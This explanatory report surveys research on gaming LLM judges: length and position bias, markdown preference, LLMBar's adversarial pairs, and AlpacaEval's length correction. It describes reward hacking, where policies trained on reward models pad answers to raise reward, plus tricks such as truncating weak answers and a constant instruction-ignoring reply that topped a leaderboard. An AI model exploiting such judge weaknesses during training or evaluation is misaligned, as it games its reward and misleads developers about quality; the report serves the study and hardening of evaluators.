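# Gaming LLM judges: longer answers, missing texts, nested instructions and the catalogue of patterns that fool automatic evaluators

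## What is an LLM judge, and what does it mean to game one?

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) that grades text, usually another language model's output. It reads an instruction and an answer and returns a score, or it reads two answers to the same instruction and picks the better one. Developers use these judges to rank models, select training data and supply rewards during model training.

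LLM judges are used where older methods fall short. A program can check a multiple-choice answer against a key, but it can't check a travel blog post about Hawaii that way, because many different posts would be good. Older automatic metrics count the words an answer shares with a reference text, and Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) note in *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* that these metrics do poorly on tasks like story writing. Human experts can grade a story, but they are slow, expensive and not always consistent.

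Two benchmarks from 2023 made it common to use models as graders. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues introduced MT-Bench, a set of 80 open-ended, multi-turn questions in eight categories, from roleplay to mathematics, in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023). They found that GPT-4's verdicts matched human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as two people agreed with each other. AlpacaEval has a judge compare a model's answers with GPT-4's and reports a win rate, the share of comparisons that the model wins. Both benchmarks are still in use. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), for example, compares models as recent as Claude Opus 4.5 on them.

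### Three ways to ask for a verdict

*Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (Zeng, Yu and colleagues, 2023) includes the example instruction "Give three tips for staying healthy". Suppose one model replies "Sleep enough, walk every day, eat vegetables", and another writes a friendly opening, seven tips under headings and an encouraging close. The longer answer looks better but doesn't follow the instruction to give three tips.

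In pairwise judging, the judge receives the instruction and both answers and picks the better one. Some prompts allow a tie. With the simplest prompt that Zeng and colleagues tried, the judge can't declare a tie and must output only the name of the better answer.

With a single score, the judge rates one answer at a time, typically from 1 to 5 or from 1 to 10. It might give the seven-tip answer a 9 and the one-liner a 7 without comparing the two.

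A rubric splits the question into a list of criteria for one prompt. The judge marks each criterion as met or not met, and the score is the number met. For the health instruction, GPT-4 proposed three questions: whether the answer gives exactly three tips, whether the tips are relevant and beneficial, and whether it leaves out everything beyond the three tips. Zeng and colleagues gave these questions to the judge as guidance for a pairwise choice, but the questions would work just as well as a rubric. The one-line answer would then score three out of three, and the seven-tip answer would score one.

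Zheng and colleagues point out that pairwise judging is hard to scale because the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of models, while single scores can miss small differences and may shift when the judge model changes. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, tested both formats on 11 open-weight judges, adapting the same basic prompt and counting the answer with the higher single score as the winner. Over five test sets, pairwise verdicts matched the human label 72.3% of the time and single scores 67.8%. On pairs designed to mislead a judge, single scores did better, at 65.0% against 61.7% for pairwise verdicts. Perhaps a plain answer suffers less when the judge does not see a polished one beside it, though the experiment does not isolate the cause.

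### Bias, pattern and gaming

Writers on LLM judges tend to use "bias" for several different things, and it helps to distinguish them. *OffsetBias* (Park, Jwa and colleagues, 2024) catalogues six things that fool judges. It first uses "bias" for the patterns that judges overrate, then defines each of the six as a tendency of the judge.

A bias is a judge's tendency to pick answers with some feature, whatever their quality. A pattern is a feature of the answer, such as headings or an impressive citation. It becomes a judge-hacking pattern when it recurs across answers and raises the judge's score without making them better. Gaming a judge means using such a pattern to raise the score. A developer can do this on purpose, for instance by telling a model to write long answers before entering it in a benchmark. Training can also lead a model to do it without anyone intending it, if the judge's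 score is the reward and the pattern is an easy way to raise it.

A pattern can work on one judge and fail on another. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five judges pairs of answers with the same content, one in markdown (headings, bullets, bold type) and one in plain prose. The bias score was the share of verdicts for markdown minus the share for prose. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored +0.76 and GPT-4o scored +0.10, so adding markdown would probably help far more against Gemini 2.5 Pro than against GPT-4o.

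Those markdown verdicts show a preference for markdown, but they aren't errors, since neither answer was better. Two human annotators showed a slight preference too, choosing the markdown version 57% of the time on a small subsample. Picking a longer answer isn't necessarily a mistake either, because the longer answer may be more complete. In this report, a preference counts as an error when the judge picks an answer known to be worse. Park and colleagues use a similar test, in which the judge fails when style affects its decision more than critical errors in the answer do.

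Ordinary preference data often does not meet the "known to be better" condition. One item in AlpacaFarm, a dataset of human preferences, asks for a single yes-or-no question. The two outputs are "Did you have lunch today?" and "Did you attend the meeting?", and the lunch question is recorded as the winner. A judge that picks the meeting question has not made an error. Human annotators agree with each other on only 66% of AlpacaFarm's pairs, where coin flips would give 50%.

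### How LLMBar tests a judge

Meta-evaluation tests a judge on pairs of answers where the better one is already known. Zeng and colleagues built LLMBar for this purpose. It has 419 pairs of answers, each with an instruction and a label for the answer that follows it. The researchers checked every pair by hand. When two experts labeled each pair in a sample of 80, they agreed on 94%.

The Natural subset holds 100 pairs from existing preference datasets. The researchers threw out items that depended on taste and rewrote others until one answer was objectively right. For example, a request to "invert" the sentence "The trees were covered with snow" could mean negating it or reordering it. They changed the request to ask for a syntactic inversion and corrected one answer to "Covered with snow were the trees".

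The remaining 319 pairs are adversarial. Each sets an answer that follows the instruction, often a plain one, against an answer that does not but usually looks better. There are four subsets:

- Neighbor (134 pairs). The researchers searched a dataset for the instruction closest in meaning to the original, subject to a cap on similarity so that the two still differed. A weak model answered the original; the rival answer came from a stronger source that had answered the neighbour. One user wants the surface area of a cube with side length 4. The correct answer is just "96", and the rival explains the general formula for any cube.
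- GPTInst (92 pairs). GPT-4 wrote the altered instruction and ChatGPT answered it. A question about the phrase "smaller fish to fry" thus meets a fluent explanation of "bigger fish to fry".
- GPTOut (47 pairs). GPT-4 received the original instruction and orders to write something that seems helpful and isn't. Asked to make up a nickname, it offered "Nickname". Most attempts were either correct or obviously bad, which kept this subset small. GPT-4 judges may also have an unfair advantage on text that GPT-4 wrote.
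- Manual (46 pairs). The researchers wrote these themselves. To the question of what happened in Catalonia on October 1, 2017, one answer is "There was an independence referendum." The other is a paragraph on Catalan culture, the economy and political tensions that never mentions the vote.

To build the adversarial set, the researchers had four ChatGPT-based judges assess each candidate pair in both orders, and dropped the pair if most of the eight verdicts were right. The set therefore over-represents pairs that ChatGPT got wrong, which affects how to read the scores.

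Park and colleagues reported in 2024 that GPT-4o averaged 79.0% across the four adversarial subsets and GPT-3.5 averaged 31.0%. Guessing would give 50%. GPT-3.5 scored 80.5% on the Natural pairs but usually chose the wrong answer on the adversarial ones. Its low score there is partly due to the filter, which selected against a model of the same family.

The top scores from 2026 are higher. Shi and colleagues used their own prompt and measured 85.4% for GPT-4o and 85.3% for GPT-4.1 on the adversarial pairs. Their prompt differs from the one in the 2024 test, so GPT-4o's higher score is not evidence that the model improved. GPT-4.1 reached 88.6% when it also saw reference answers, but that gain is somewhat inflated because an expert had corrected 23 of the references, all for pairs that GPT-4o had previously judged wrongly.

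Soumik tested judges on 200 LLMBar pairs. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 83.5% and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 74.0%, which rose to 87.0% when the prompt required step-by-step analysis before the verdict. These judges could also answer "tie", which always counted as a miss, so their scores are not exactly comparable with the others. Small judges remain easy to mislead. In *VERA*, Xu, Razak and colleagues (2026) tuned Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters as judges. With standard tuning methods, the models scored between 55% and 60% on the adversarial subsets. With the paper's own method, they scored 65.0% and 70.2%.

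For comparison, the human experts agreed on 95% of the adversarial pairs they saw. The judges in these tests all date from 2025 or earlier, and the stronger models of late 2026 may well have closed some of the remaining gap.

### Why each pair appears in both orders

Position bias is a judge's tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. To measure it, Zheng and colleagues in 2023 had GPT-3.5 answer each opening MT-Bench question twice, then asked three LLM judges to compare the two similar answers in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict after the swap in 65.0% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 46.2% and Claude-v1 in 23.8%. Claude-v1 favoured whichever answer came first 75.0% of the time. The test was hard, since even a person could not always tell the answers apart.

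Park and colleagues leave position bias out of their catalogue because it is not tied to any particular answer. A model can't get its answer shown first by writing it differently. But the bias can still distort a meta-evaluation. If the better answer always came first, a judge that always picked the first answer would score 100%. If the judge saw every pair in both orders and the results were averaged, its score would drop to 50%, the same as chance.

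That is why Zeng and colleagues query each judge twice per pair, once in each order. They report both accuracy and how often the two verdicts agree, and these numbers can differ widely. SteamSHP, a small preference model, gave the same verdict in both orders on 88.8% of the adversarial pairs, but its accuracy was only 31.1%.

How much position bias judges still show in 2026 depends on how it is measured. Soumik showed judges two identical answers, allowed ties, and found a position bias of at most 0.04. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) compares 21 judges on MT-Bench by how far the first slot's share of wins is from one half. The difference was 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.192 for the small Qwen 3 8B. Other results look much worse. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) reports that when ties were not allowed, judges chose the same slot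 in both orders for between 24% (GPT-OSS-120b) and 53% (DeepSeek-V3.1) of summary pairs. In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026), swapping the order of two long answers changed GPT-5.2's verdict 55.6% of the time on one dataset.

These findings are compatible. If a judge picks the first slot in both orders on some pairs and the second slot in both orders on equally many, it has no net lean, but its verdict flips on every one of those pairs. According to *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), the bias is strongest when the two answers are close in quality, as competing summaries of one article often are. The lean doesn't always favour the first answer. In the data of *BayesJudge* (2026), also on summaries, Claude Haiku 4.5 picked the second slot in both orders 794 times and the first slot once, while the counts for DeepSeek-V4-Flash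 were 68 and 38.

A judge that grades one answer at a time can't favor an answer for its position, but its prompt still lists the score options and criteria in some order. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) tests for position bias in both lists by rotating them.

For pairwise judging, Zheng and colleagues proposed the cautious rule of running the judge with the answers in both orders, counting a win only if the same answer wins twice, and otherwise calling a tie. The rule suits data in which some answers are about equally good. On MT-Bench, it raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's agreement with human labels from 63.5% to 68.2% in Soumik's tests, but on LLMBar it cut GPT-4o's accuracy from 73.4% to 62.3%. Soumik's interpretation is that the rule discards correct verdicts. That is true in a sense, but a verdict that reverses with the order was right partly by luck. LLMBar has no ties, so a pair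 that the judge gets right in only one order counts as wrong under this rule. Averaging the two orders, as Zeng and colleagues do, gives it half credit.

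## How can lengthening an answer raise its score?

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues tested whether LLM judges would prefer an answer that makes every point twice. They took 23 MT-Bench answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 reword each list without adding information, and put the reworded list in front of the original. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each preferred the longer version for 21 of the 23 answers (91.3%), and GPT-4 preferred it for two (8.7%).

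The same judges always called a tie when they saw two identical answers, so the restated list changed their verdicts. Padding is text that makes an answer longer without adding information. Length bias, which many papers call verbosity bias, is a judge's tendency to prefer the longer answer whatever its quality.

The repeated-list test used crude padding and a small sample of 23 answers. Saito, Wataoka and colleagues (2023), in *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models*, tested ordinary answers instead. Vicuna-7B, a small open-weight model, wrote 100 answers to each of three creative prompts, including the Hawaii travel post, and GPT-4 compared pairs in both orders. GPT-4 tended to prefer the longer answer, and almost always chose it when the gap in length was large. The paper notes that this doesn't prove bias, because the longer answers may have been better.

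They then compared GPT-4 with people, using HH-RLHF, a dataset in which a person has marked the more helpful of two conversations. People tended to choose the longer one too, and GPT-4 usually agreed with them when they did. When the person had chosen the shorter one, GPT-4 often picked the longer one anyway. The paper measures the difference like this:

length bias = P(judge disagrees | person chose the shorter) − P(judge disagrees | person chose the longer)

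A judge scores zero if it disagrees with people equally often whether they preferred the shorter or the longer conversation. GPT-4 scored 0.328 and GPT-3.5 scored 0.428. GPT-4's score means that its rate of disagreement was about 33 percentage points higher when the person had preferred the shorter conversation.

Some of that gap may come from labeling errors. The dataset has only one label per pair, and if longer answers are usually better, a vote for the shorter one is more likely to be wrong. Suppose the longer answer really is better in 60% of pairs and annotators get one pair in five wrong. A perfect judge would then score 0.13 on this measure. So 0.328 probably overstates GPT-4's bias, but we can't work out by how much from single labels. The comparison between the two judges is more reliable because both were measured against the same labels.

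### Where the preference comes from

One likely source of the bias toward longer answers is the data used to train models on human preferences. A preference dataset contains pairs of answers, with the preferred answer in each pair marked. Developers use it to train a reward model, which scores an answer with a single number that serves as the reward in reinforcement learning.

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) studied three such datasets: WebGPT (long answers to open questions, with human labels), Stack (technical questions, with upvotes as labels) and RLCD (synthetic conversations with automatic labels). In each, the longer answer was preferred only slightly more than half the time, but the reward models' scores still tracked length closely. The correlations below are averages over sets of eight answers to the same prompt.

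| Dataset | Preferred answer is the longer one | Correlation of reward with length | The same, after balancing the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 55.7% | 0.72 | −0.13 |
| Stack | 59.6% | 0.55 | −0.09 |
| RLCD | 63.1% | 0.67 | 0.62 |

To find out how a mild imbalance becomes a strong correlation, the researchers followed each pair through training. Length is easier for a reward model to learn than quality. On most pairs, the model barely learned to tell the two answers apart. Where it did learn with confidence, the longer answer had mostly won, and when it was confidently wrong, it had usually scored the longer answer higher.

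Balancing the data so that the longer answer won as often as the shorter one at every gap in length did not reliably help. On WebGPT, the correlation between length and reward disappeared, but accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. That reward model had apparently learned little besides length. On RLCD, the correlation remained almost as strong.

The policy, the model that reinforcement learning trains on these rewards, also learns to write longer answers. On WebGPT, its average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens (word pieces). When Singhal and colleagues compared rewards before and after training for answers of about the same length, only 2% of the gain in reward remained on WebGPT, 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack, and the rest came from writing longer answers.

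They also threw the reward model away and used this formula, where L is a target length:

reward = 1 − |length / L − 1|

A panel of LLM judges preferred policies trained with a reward that contained no information about quality to the starting model in 56% of comparisons on WebGPT, 59% on Stack and 64% on RLCD. Policies trained with the learned reward models did about as well, at 58%, 58% and 63%.

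The judges were responding to more than length, though. Taking the longest of eight answers from the WebGPT starting model gave longer text than the length-only policy (141 tokens against 118) but won only 48% of the time. The researchers suspect that a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model ruled out repetition, so the policy's answers could only get longer by becoming more descriptive.

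These reward models date from 2023 and were built on a 7-billion-parameter Llama. Chat models like GPT-4 were also trained on human preferences and may have learned the same shortcut. Saito and colleagues offer this as a possible explanation but do not establish the cause.

Park and colleagues make a similar argument about open-weight judges from 2023 and 2024. GPT-4 wrote most of the preferred answers in those judges' training sets, and it tends to write at length. On 17 pairs in which the worse answer was longer, each shown in both orders, the judge PandaLM scored 0%, AutoJ 11.8% and the smaller Prometheus 2 17.6%, while GPT-4o scored 91.2%. However, Llama 3 8B scored 23.5% on these pairs as an ordinary chat model and 76.5% after the researchers trained it on about 268,000 items of existing preference data. So preference data doesn't always make length bias worse, and a model can have a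 strong length bias before anyone trains it as a judge.

### Desirability and information mass

Training data may explain how a judge came to favour length, but not what it responds to in a longer answer. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, argue that length matters mainly through the information it carries. They split the quality that a judge e sees in an answer z to an instruction x into two parts:

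Q(z|x) ∝ D(z|x) + H(z|x)

D is desirability, the probability that the judge accepts the answer. It depends on things like consistency and toxicity and, by definition, not on length. H is information mass, the amount of information the judge sees in the answer. The paper estimates it with conditional entropy, which grows when the text adds new material and stays flat when the text repeats itself. The researchers assume that D and H add together, and they test this by changing one while holding the other roughly steady.

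In the main experiments, a GPT-4 model from November 2023 wrote the answers and also judged them against its own usual answers to the 805 AlpacaEval instructions, so a win rate of 50% means no change. To vary desirability, the researchers asked for answers that were biased, self-contradictory, illogical, toxic or full of broad, unrelated detail. Their win rates were all well below 50%, though their information mass was similar to that of the usual answers. Pasting the usual answer three times in a row tripled the length and left the information mass unchanged, and the win rate was also below 50%.

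The experiment varied information mass by asking for either concise or detailed answers, then comparing them with a set of GPT-4 answers. The concise answers won 16.0% of comparisons and the detailed ones 65.8%. A prompt that asked for detail, relevance and logic together reached 70.2%. When GPT-3.5 wrote the answers, that prompt raised its win rate against the same GPT-4 answers from 15.5% to 29.9%.

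The researchers also had GPT-4 answer every instruction within five length bands, and compared the results with its usual answers, which averaged 364 words.

| Length band (words) | Average length (words) | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0–200 | 146 | 20.7% |
| 200–400 | 355 | 47.3% |
| 400–600 | 541 | 62.6% |
| 600–800 | 708 | 71.2% |
| 800–1,000 | 913 | 67.0% |

Information mass rises all the way down the table, but the win rate drops in the last band. Hu and colleagues attribute this drop to falling desirability, since very long answers become less consistent. That's plausible, but they don't measure desirability separately here, so the drop itself is their only evidence.

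The theory fits GPT-4 well, because GPT-4 rejected the pasted answers and nearly all of the restated lists. It fits GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 less well, because they preferred lists that contained nothing new. Information mass may well depend on the judge, with a weak judge counting a paraphrase as new information, but that would make the theory hard to refute.

### Comparing answers of similar length

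If length raises the score by increasing information mass, one remedy is to compare answers of similar length. Hu and colleagues' AdapAlpaca benchmark does this by using GPT-4's answers from five length bands as references. For example, it compares a 450-word answer with the reference from the 400–600-word band.

Twenty-five people who work in the tech industry judged the same pairs. When answer lengths were matched, GPT-4's win rates for the concise, detailed and combined prompts were within about one percentage point of the human win rates. On ordinary AlpacaEval, they differed by three to five points. Matching lengths also reduces some measured gains. Training on preference pairs raised the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 2's win rate on AlpacaEval by 8.3 points, while its answers grew from 184 to 267 words. With matched lengths, the gain was 7.0 points, so most of the improvement was not due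 to length.

More recent judges also favor longer answers less when lengths are matched. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) had four judges, among them GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.1, compare summaries of 200 news articles. The longer summary won about 74% of the decided pairs. The researchers then limited each summary to 10% of the article's length, counting the words in each draft and sending it back to the model until it fit. With lengths nearly equal, the longer summary won about 57%.

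Park and colleagues grouped LLMBar pairs by the ratio of the bad answer's length to the good one's, and found that accuracy fell once the bad answer was more than twice as long. They used this as a working rule, keeping answers within a factor of two in the parts of their test set that weren't about length. The estimate comes from a single judge, the Llama 3 8B they had trained on existing preference data, and length probably matters at much smaller gaps when the answers are otherwise similar. In the uncontrolled news summaries, the winner was only 13 or 14 words longer on average.

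Matching lengths can show which of two 900-word answers is better, but not whether the question needed 900 words. If a model padded every answer, its answers would be compared with references that GPT-4 had lengthened to match, so the padding would not be penalized.

### Is it a mistake to prefer the longer answer?

Suppose a user asks how to cook dried red kidney beans. One answer is "Soak them overnight, then simmer until soft." A longer answer adds that the beans must first boil hard for at least ten minutes, because they contain a toxin that gentle simmering may not destroy. This warning is the most important part of the answer, so a judge should prefer the longer version.

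Suppose the longer answer also ended with the line "So remember to soak the beans, boil them hard and then simmer them until they are tender." This repeats three steps that the reader has just seen, so it is a small version of the restated list. A judge might reasonably call a tie or prefer the answer without the line, but has no good reason to prefer the answer with it. Some judges of 2025 can tell useful additions from padding. All five that Soumik tested chose a complete answer over a cut-off one at least 88% of the time, while only three leaned towards padded answers.

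People often want more text. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) found that length carried more weight than any other feature in people's ratings of AI answers. In the same study, 24% of participants asked at least once for a longer or more detailed response, while 7% asked for a shorter one. In Hu and colleagues' test, human judges gave the detailed answers a win rate of 61.6% and the concise ones 10.8%, penalizing short answers even more than GPT-4 did.

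Short answers can also leave out things that matter. In *Remembered as Brief* (2026), when Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was told that the user likes short answers, its median answer shrank from 478 words to 84, and the share of decision-critical items it kept fell from 88% to 70%. Saito and colleagues accept that length should have some influence on a judge's verdict, and that a judge standing in for human annotators only needs to match the verdicts they would give.

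On that view, a judge's preference for longer answers is an error only to the extent that people don't share it. *AudioJudge* (2025) tests for this error with pairs of spoken answers that people had rated as equal. Every audio model tested as a judge still tended to prefer the longer answer. The effect on rankings was small, because such ties made up only about 20% of the data.

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) rewrote answers to exaggerate one of five features and collected three human judgments on each of 100 pairs per feature. Their LLM judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) differed most from the human majority on length and vagueness. The lengthened answers contained new information as well as padding. In the paper's example, the longer version of a sentence about the benefits of exercise adds a recommended daily duration and a mention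 of cortisol. The result still shows that the judges and the people valued the additions differently.

Agreement with people is a weak standard when length sways their choices. In the clinical answers of *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), the preferred responses were systematically longer, but preference was associated with worse results on safety-critical criteria. In the original comparisons of *JudgmentBench* (2026), by contrast, the better output was also the longer one 99.3% of the time, while human annotators picked the better one 66.9% of the time. A judge that always chose the longer output would have beaten the annotators, so a high score on pairs like these is no evidence that a judge can recognise quality.

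The clearest errors come from pairs in which the instruction itself determines the better answer. In one of Park and colleagues' test cases, the instruction is to write a quick adventure story that includes the words "sailors" and "boat". The shorter story uses both words, while the longer one, about three times the length, has a treasure map and a dragon but contains neither word. GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and four open-weight judges all chose the longer story. AutoJ's explanation included the false claim that this story used the given words effectively.

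## Can a statistical correction remove the advantage of length?

When a judge overrates long answers, the maintainers of a benchmark can keep the judge and its verdicts, estimate how much of each model's win rate comes from length, and remove that part. AlpacaEval is the best-documented case, and the main results on it date from early 2024.

AlpacaEval uses 805 instructions chosen to represent what people typed into a web demo of Alpaca, an early instruction-following model. In early 2024, GPT-4 Turbo was both the baseline and the judge. For each instruction, the judge received the baseline's and the tested model's answers in random order and returned the probability that the tested model's answer was better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities.

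*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) explains why the benchmark did not control for length at first. It was a tool for developing Alpaca, and people had shown similar biases in the data the developers analysed. But it later became a public leaderboard, with more than 120 models by March 2024, and a high rank became valuable.

To measure the effect of length, the researchers prompted the same models to answer either as concisely as possible or in as much detail as possible. GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against its own usual answers was 22.9% with the concise prompt and 64.3% with the detailed one. Claude 2.1's win rate rose from 15.7% to 24.4% when it was asked for detail, well above the 15.8% that the June 2023 version of GPT-4 scored with its usual prompt.

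### How the correction works

Dubois and colleagues wanted to know what the win rate would be if the model's answers were as long as the baseline's. The estimate is called the length-controlled win rate. They get it from a logistic regression, a standard statistical model for outcomes such as a win or a loss. The regression adds several terms into a score t and turns the score into a probability:

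logistic(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

A score of zero gives 50%, a positive score gives more and a negative score gives less. For a tested model m, a baseline b and an instruction x, the score is:

t = (θₘ − θ_b) + φ · tanh(d / s) + (ψₘ − ψ_b) · γₓ

- The model term, θₘ − θ_b, stands for how much better m's answers are than the baseline's in general, leaving length aside.
- The length term uses d, the length of m's answer minus the length of the baseline's, divided by s, the standard deviation of these differences. The function tanh runs from −1 to 1 and flattens out at both ends, so each further stretch of text counts for less. The coefficient φ measures how strongly the verdicts on m's answers follow length.
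- The instruction term uses γₓ, the difficulty of the instruction for the baseline, and ψ, which captures how much a model's results depend on that difficulty. A baseline that is poor at coding will lose more often on coding instructions, whatever the length of the answers. Including this term makes the other estimates more precise.

The researchers first estimate the difficulty of every instruction from all the models together. They then keep those values fixed and fit the remaining coefficients for each model separately, so adding a new model to the leaderboard doesn't change the scores of the old ones. Finally, they set the length term to zero and average the predicted probabilities:

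length-controlled win rate = 100 × average over x of logistic((θₘ − θ_b) + (ψₘ − ψ_b) · γₓ)

Nobody shortens an answer, and the judge makes no new comparisons. The corrected figure is a prediction from verdicts that already exist.

Suppose two models are equally good, so the model term is zero, and the instruction term is also zero. Let φ be 1, and let m's answer be one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. The score is then tanh(1), or 0.76, and the predicted win rate is 68%. Setting the length term to zero brings the win rate back to 50%. An answer two standard deviations longer would win 72% of the time, and even a much longer one would not exceed 73%, because tanh never exceeds 1.

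Now suppose that m wins only 60% of comparisons with an answer one standard deviation longer. A win rate of 60% corresponds to a score of 0.41. Subtracting 0.76 leaves −0.36 (after rounding), which gives a corrected win rate of 41%, so a model can win most of its comparisons and still rank below the baseline after the correction.

The formula keeps two useful properties of the plain win rate. A model compared with itself gets 50%, and swapping the two models turns a win rate of 30% into 70%, because every term changes sign.

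### Cheating with short answers

A correction for length gives developers a new way to cheat. They could cut a model's weak answers to a few characters and leave its strong answers at full length. The model would then lose when its answer is short and win when the lengths match. A simple regression would attribute the losses to length and predict a high win rate at equal length.

Dubois and colleagues tried this on answers from GPT-4. The correction raised the doctored answers' win rate from a raw 3.7% to 25.9%. To limit this increase, they added regularisation, a penalty that keeps φ small unless the data clearly support a larger value. The fit then explains poor results through the model term first and uses length only for what is left over. This lowered the corrected win rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw figure. The penalty had almost no effect on the scores of models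 that nobody had manipulated.

The researchers also compared their method with two simpler ones that others had proposed. A length-balanced win rate averages the model's win rate when its answer is longer than the baseline's and its win rate when its answer is shorter. A length-normalised win rate divides the raw win rate by a function of the average difference in length. In the table, the spread is the standard deviation of a model's win rate across the concise, usual and detailed prompts, relative to the size of the win rate.

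| Metric | Points gained by truncating answers | Spread across prompts | Rank correlation with Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw win rate | 0.0 | 26% | 0.94 |
| Length-controlled | 8.5 | 10% | 0.98 |
| Length-normalised | 3.6 | 15% | 0.96 |
| Length-balanced | 40.8 | 15% | 0.95 |

The length-balanced rate is easy to cheat because each group counts for half of the score, however few answers it contains, so a handful of strong, long answers can make up for hundreds of truncated ones. Of the three corrections, the length-normalised rate resists truncation best, but it no longer behaves like a win rate. For example, the rates of two models against each other need not add up to 100%.

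### How much of the advantage disappeared

The length-controlled win rate was much less sensitive to the verbosity prompts for some models than for others.

| Model | Concise: raw | Concise: corrected | Usual: raw | Usual: corrected | Detailed: raw | Detailed: corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (November 2023) | 22.9% | 41.9% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 64.3% | 51.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7% | 23.0% | 18.3% | 23.7% | 24.6% | 23.2% |
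| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4% | 21.6% | 15.8% | 30.2% | 23.2% | 33.8% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% | 18.2% | 15.7% | 25.3% | 24.4% | 30.3% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4% | 15.8% | 9.2% | 19.3% | 12.8% | 22.0% |

GPT-4 Turbo's range shrank from 41 points to 10, and Mixtral's almost vanished. The win rate of the June 2023 version of GPT-4 (gpt4_0613 on the leaderboard) still went from 21.6% to 33.8%, a range of 12 points compared with 14 before the correction. GPT-3.5's range grew slightly. This is partly because the correction raised these models' win rates, and a point is easier to gain at 30% than at 10%. On the regression's own scale, which allows for this, the range for the June 2023 GPT-4 fell by about two fifths. But asking Claude 2.1 for detail was still enough to bring it level with the June 2023 GPT-4's usual answers.

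Some of the remaining difference may be deserved, since a detailed answer can be more useful. But part of it probably comes from a weakness in the method, which estimates φ by comparing a model's longer answers with its shorter ones. If a prompt makes nearly every answer much longer than the baseline's, tanh is close to 1 throughout, and the regression can't separate the effect of length from general quality. The penalty on φ then shifts the difference into the model term, where it counts as quality.

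Dubois and colleagues also checked whether the corrected ranking was closer to human opinion. They compared it with Chatbot Arena, a website where users send a prompt to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. Across 38 models, the correction raised the rank correlation between AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98, where 1 means the same order. A bootstrap test, which repeats the comparison on resampled data, gave a p-value of 0.07, which is suggestive but above the usual threshold of 0.05.

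*WildBench* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2024) reported a result less favourable to length correction, using 14 models and a Chatbot Arena ranking based on hard English prompts. The rank correlation was 0.924 for the length-controlled win rate and 0.960 for the raw one. But among the top six models, the corrected scores tracked the human ratings slightly better, with an ordinary correlation of 0.892 against 0.865 for the raw scores. In samples this small, a few models changing places can reverse the result.

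The standard is also flawed, because Chatbot Arena's voters favor long answers too. If the judge's length bias were exactly as strong as the voters', removing it completely would make the judge's results match theirs less closely.

The correction changed the rankings. The June 2023 GPT-4 rose 20 places, while a version of Mistral from the company Snorkel fell eight. The Mistral version's answers were more than twice as long as GPT-4's. Open models trained on human preferences lost the most. Dubois and colleagues consider this consistent with open models having exploited the benchmark's length bias. It doesn't show that anyone did so deliberately, since Singhal and colleagues found that training against a reward model can lengthen answers by itself.

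Length is also only one of the judge's weaknesses. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng, Pang et al., 2024) reports a length-controlled win rate of 86.5% for a constant reply that ignored every instruction, compared with 57.5% for the best verified model on the leaderboard at the time. The reply's raw win rate was 76.9%, and the correction raised it because the reply was short.

### Putting the length into the instruction

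The length-controlled win rate relies on the baseline's length being a fair point of comparison. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), from Meta and New York University, argues that many instructions don't determine how long the answer should be. A request for information about the tennis player Coco Gauff could call for a few sentences or several pages. The paper proposes stating a word limit in the instruction.

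The resulting benchmark, AlpacaEval-LI, uses 802 AlpacaEval prompts, leaving out three that already contained a length limit. For each prompt, the researchers collected answers from GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large. The shortest answer became the baseline, and its length became the limit. A tested answer that exceeds the limit loses automatically. Otherwise, a judge compares it with the baseline in the usual way, without being told about the limit.

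Models from early 2024 often exceeded the length limit. The April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo did so on 49.3% of the prompts and GPT-4o on 39.0%, though Llama 3 70B did so on only 10.2%. Llama 3 70B had the highest win rate of the models tested on these prompts, at 38.5%, compared with 35.7% for GPT-4o. On the length-controlled AlpacaEval, GPT-4o scored 57.5% and Llama 3 70B 34.4%.

GPT-4o ranks lower on AlpacaEval-LI because answers that break the length limit lose automatically. Among answers that kept to the limit, GPT-4o won about 59% of its comparisons and Llama 3 70B about 43%. The win rate therefore combines answer quality with the ability to keep to a limit, so it helps that the benchmark also reports how often each model broke the limit.

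A hard length limit makes excessive padding useless without requiring a regression. The judge can still prefer the longer of two answers within the limit, so a model might gain by using every word allowed.

### Turning narrow wins into ties

Lin and colleagues chose a simpler rule for WildBench, a benchmark of 1,024 tasks from real conversations with chatbots. Its judge, GPT-4 Turbo, rates an answer against a baseline answer as much better, slightly better, equal, slightly worse or much worse, for 1, 0.5, 0, −0.5 or −1 points. If the winning answer is only slightly better and is more than K characters longer, the verdict becomes a tie.

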